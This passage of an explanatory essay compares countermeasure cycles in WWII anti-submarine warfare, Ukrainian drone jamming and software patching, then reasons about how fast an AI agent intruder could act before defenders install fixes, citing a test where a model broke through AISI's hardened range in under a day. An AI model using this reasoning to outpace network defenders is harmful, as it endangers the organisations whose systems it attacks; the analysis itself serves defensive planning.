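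As in the Bay, a small group made the diagnosis. Ukrainian military researchers compiled results from several fronts, and the military could then make one decision for every battery. Gun crews noticed that their shells were missing their targets, and an artillery commander complained about accuracy, but a crew cannot redesign a shell. Without a replacement from the manufacturer, it can fire more shells or use a different weapon.

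Drone crews have more room to adapt. Most small attack drones depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam. A crew may be able to switch to another frequency, which is routine as long as one still works. Manufacturers have also built drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them, so there is no radio link to jam. Once a workshop has designed such a drone, crews need training to fly it, but they don't have to solve the jamming problem again on every flight.

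### Flaws and fixes in software

A flaw in a widely used program gives an intruder a method that works on every computer running it. The supplier usually releases a fix, or patch, but the method stops working only on computers where somebody has installed the fix. Publishing the fix may help attackers at first, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry used that flaw to spread to computers around the world whose owners had not installed the fix.

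The invention of a countermeasure and its distribution need to be timed separately. The Germans had Metox in the summer of 1942 but did not fit it to every boat until December. Suppose 10,000 companies need a software fix, and every 30 days half of those still unprotected install it. After 90 days, 1,250 would still be open to the old method. An intruder who needs only some victims could keep using the method as a routine step, but for one who needs a particular company, it may stop working on the first day.

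By late 2026, AI had shortened some parts of this process in tests. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day to devise a way through AISI's hardened range, whereas U-boat technicians spent months on one receiver. An AI defender secured a small simulated network within minutes.

These results measure how fast AI can find a method or change settings on a network it controls. They don't measure how fast a hospital or a bank installs a supplier's fix, which depends on its staff and on what else the fix might affect. Microsoft's restriction on macros, for example, took months to have much effect on attackers.

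### When both sides can change within minutes

A software countermeasure doesn't have to be manufactured, carried to a port and bolted to a hull. If physical equipment set the pace in the Bay and in Ukraine, the countermeasure cycle in software could be much shorter. At the pace assumed earlier, one copy of the agent completes about 260,000 steps in five months but only 72 in an hour, so it would get little use out of a new method that lasted only an hour.

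Hardware caused only part of the 14-month delay in the Bay, though. The Germans took about seven of those months to recognise the radar, and they had a captured example for most of that time. AI systems that share what they learn should be much better at this kind of recognition, but only if the organisations running them let the information through.

Faster thinking doesn't remove the other delays. Suppose a defender takes four days to understand a new method and write a fix, then six more to test, approve and install it. If AI makes the understanding and writing 100 times faster, the response still takes just over six days instead of ten. In that time one copy of the agent would complete about 10,400 steps, enough to finish the hypothetical 10,000-step plan before the fix was installed.

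Defenders have good reason to test their changes. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Automatic tests can catch many such errors, but if 1% of hourly changes broke something important, a defender would cause about 22 failures in 90 days.

How long a defender is willing to test a fix depends on what the intruder is doing in the meantime. Suppose an untested fix has a 5% chance of causing an outage that costs $2 million, an expected loss of $100,000. Six days of testing is then worthwhile only if the intruder does less than about $700 of damage an hour. Many companies facing ordinary criminals would reasonably wait, but they may not know what kind of intruder they have.

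Defenders can also respond quickly without inventing anything. Within a day, Dönitz could radio his boats an order to submerge, and McCue found that this order had a longer-lasting effect on sightings than any other German innovation. But it also left the boats less time to hunt convoys, because they then took 125 hours to cross the Bay. Network defenders face the same trade-off when they disconnect machines, which may stop an intruder whose methods they don't yet understand.
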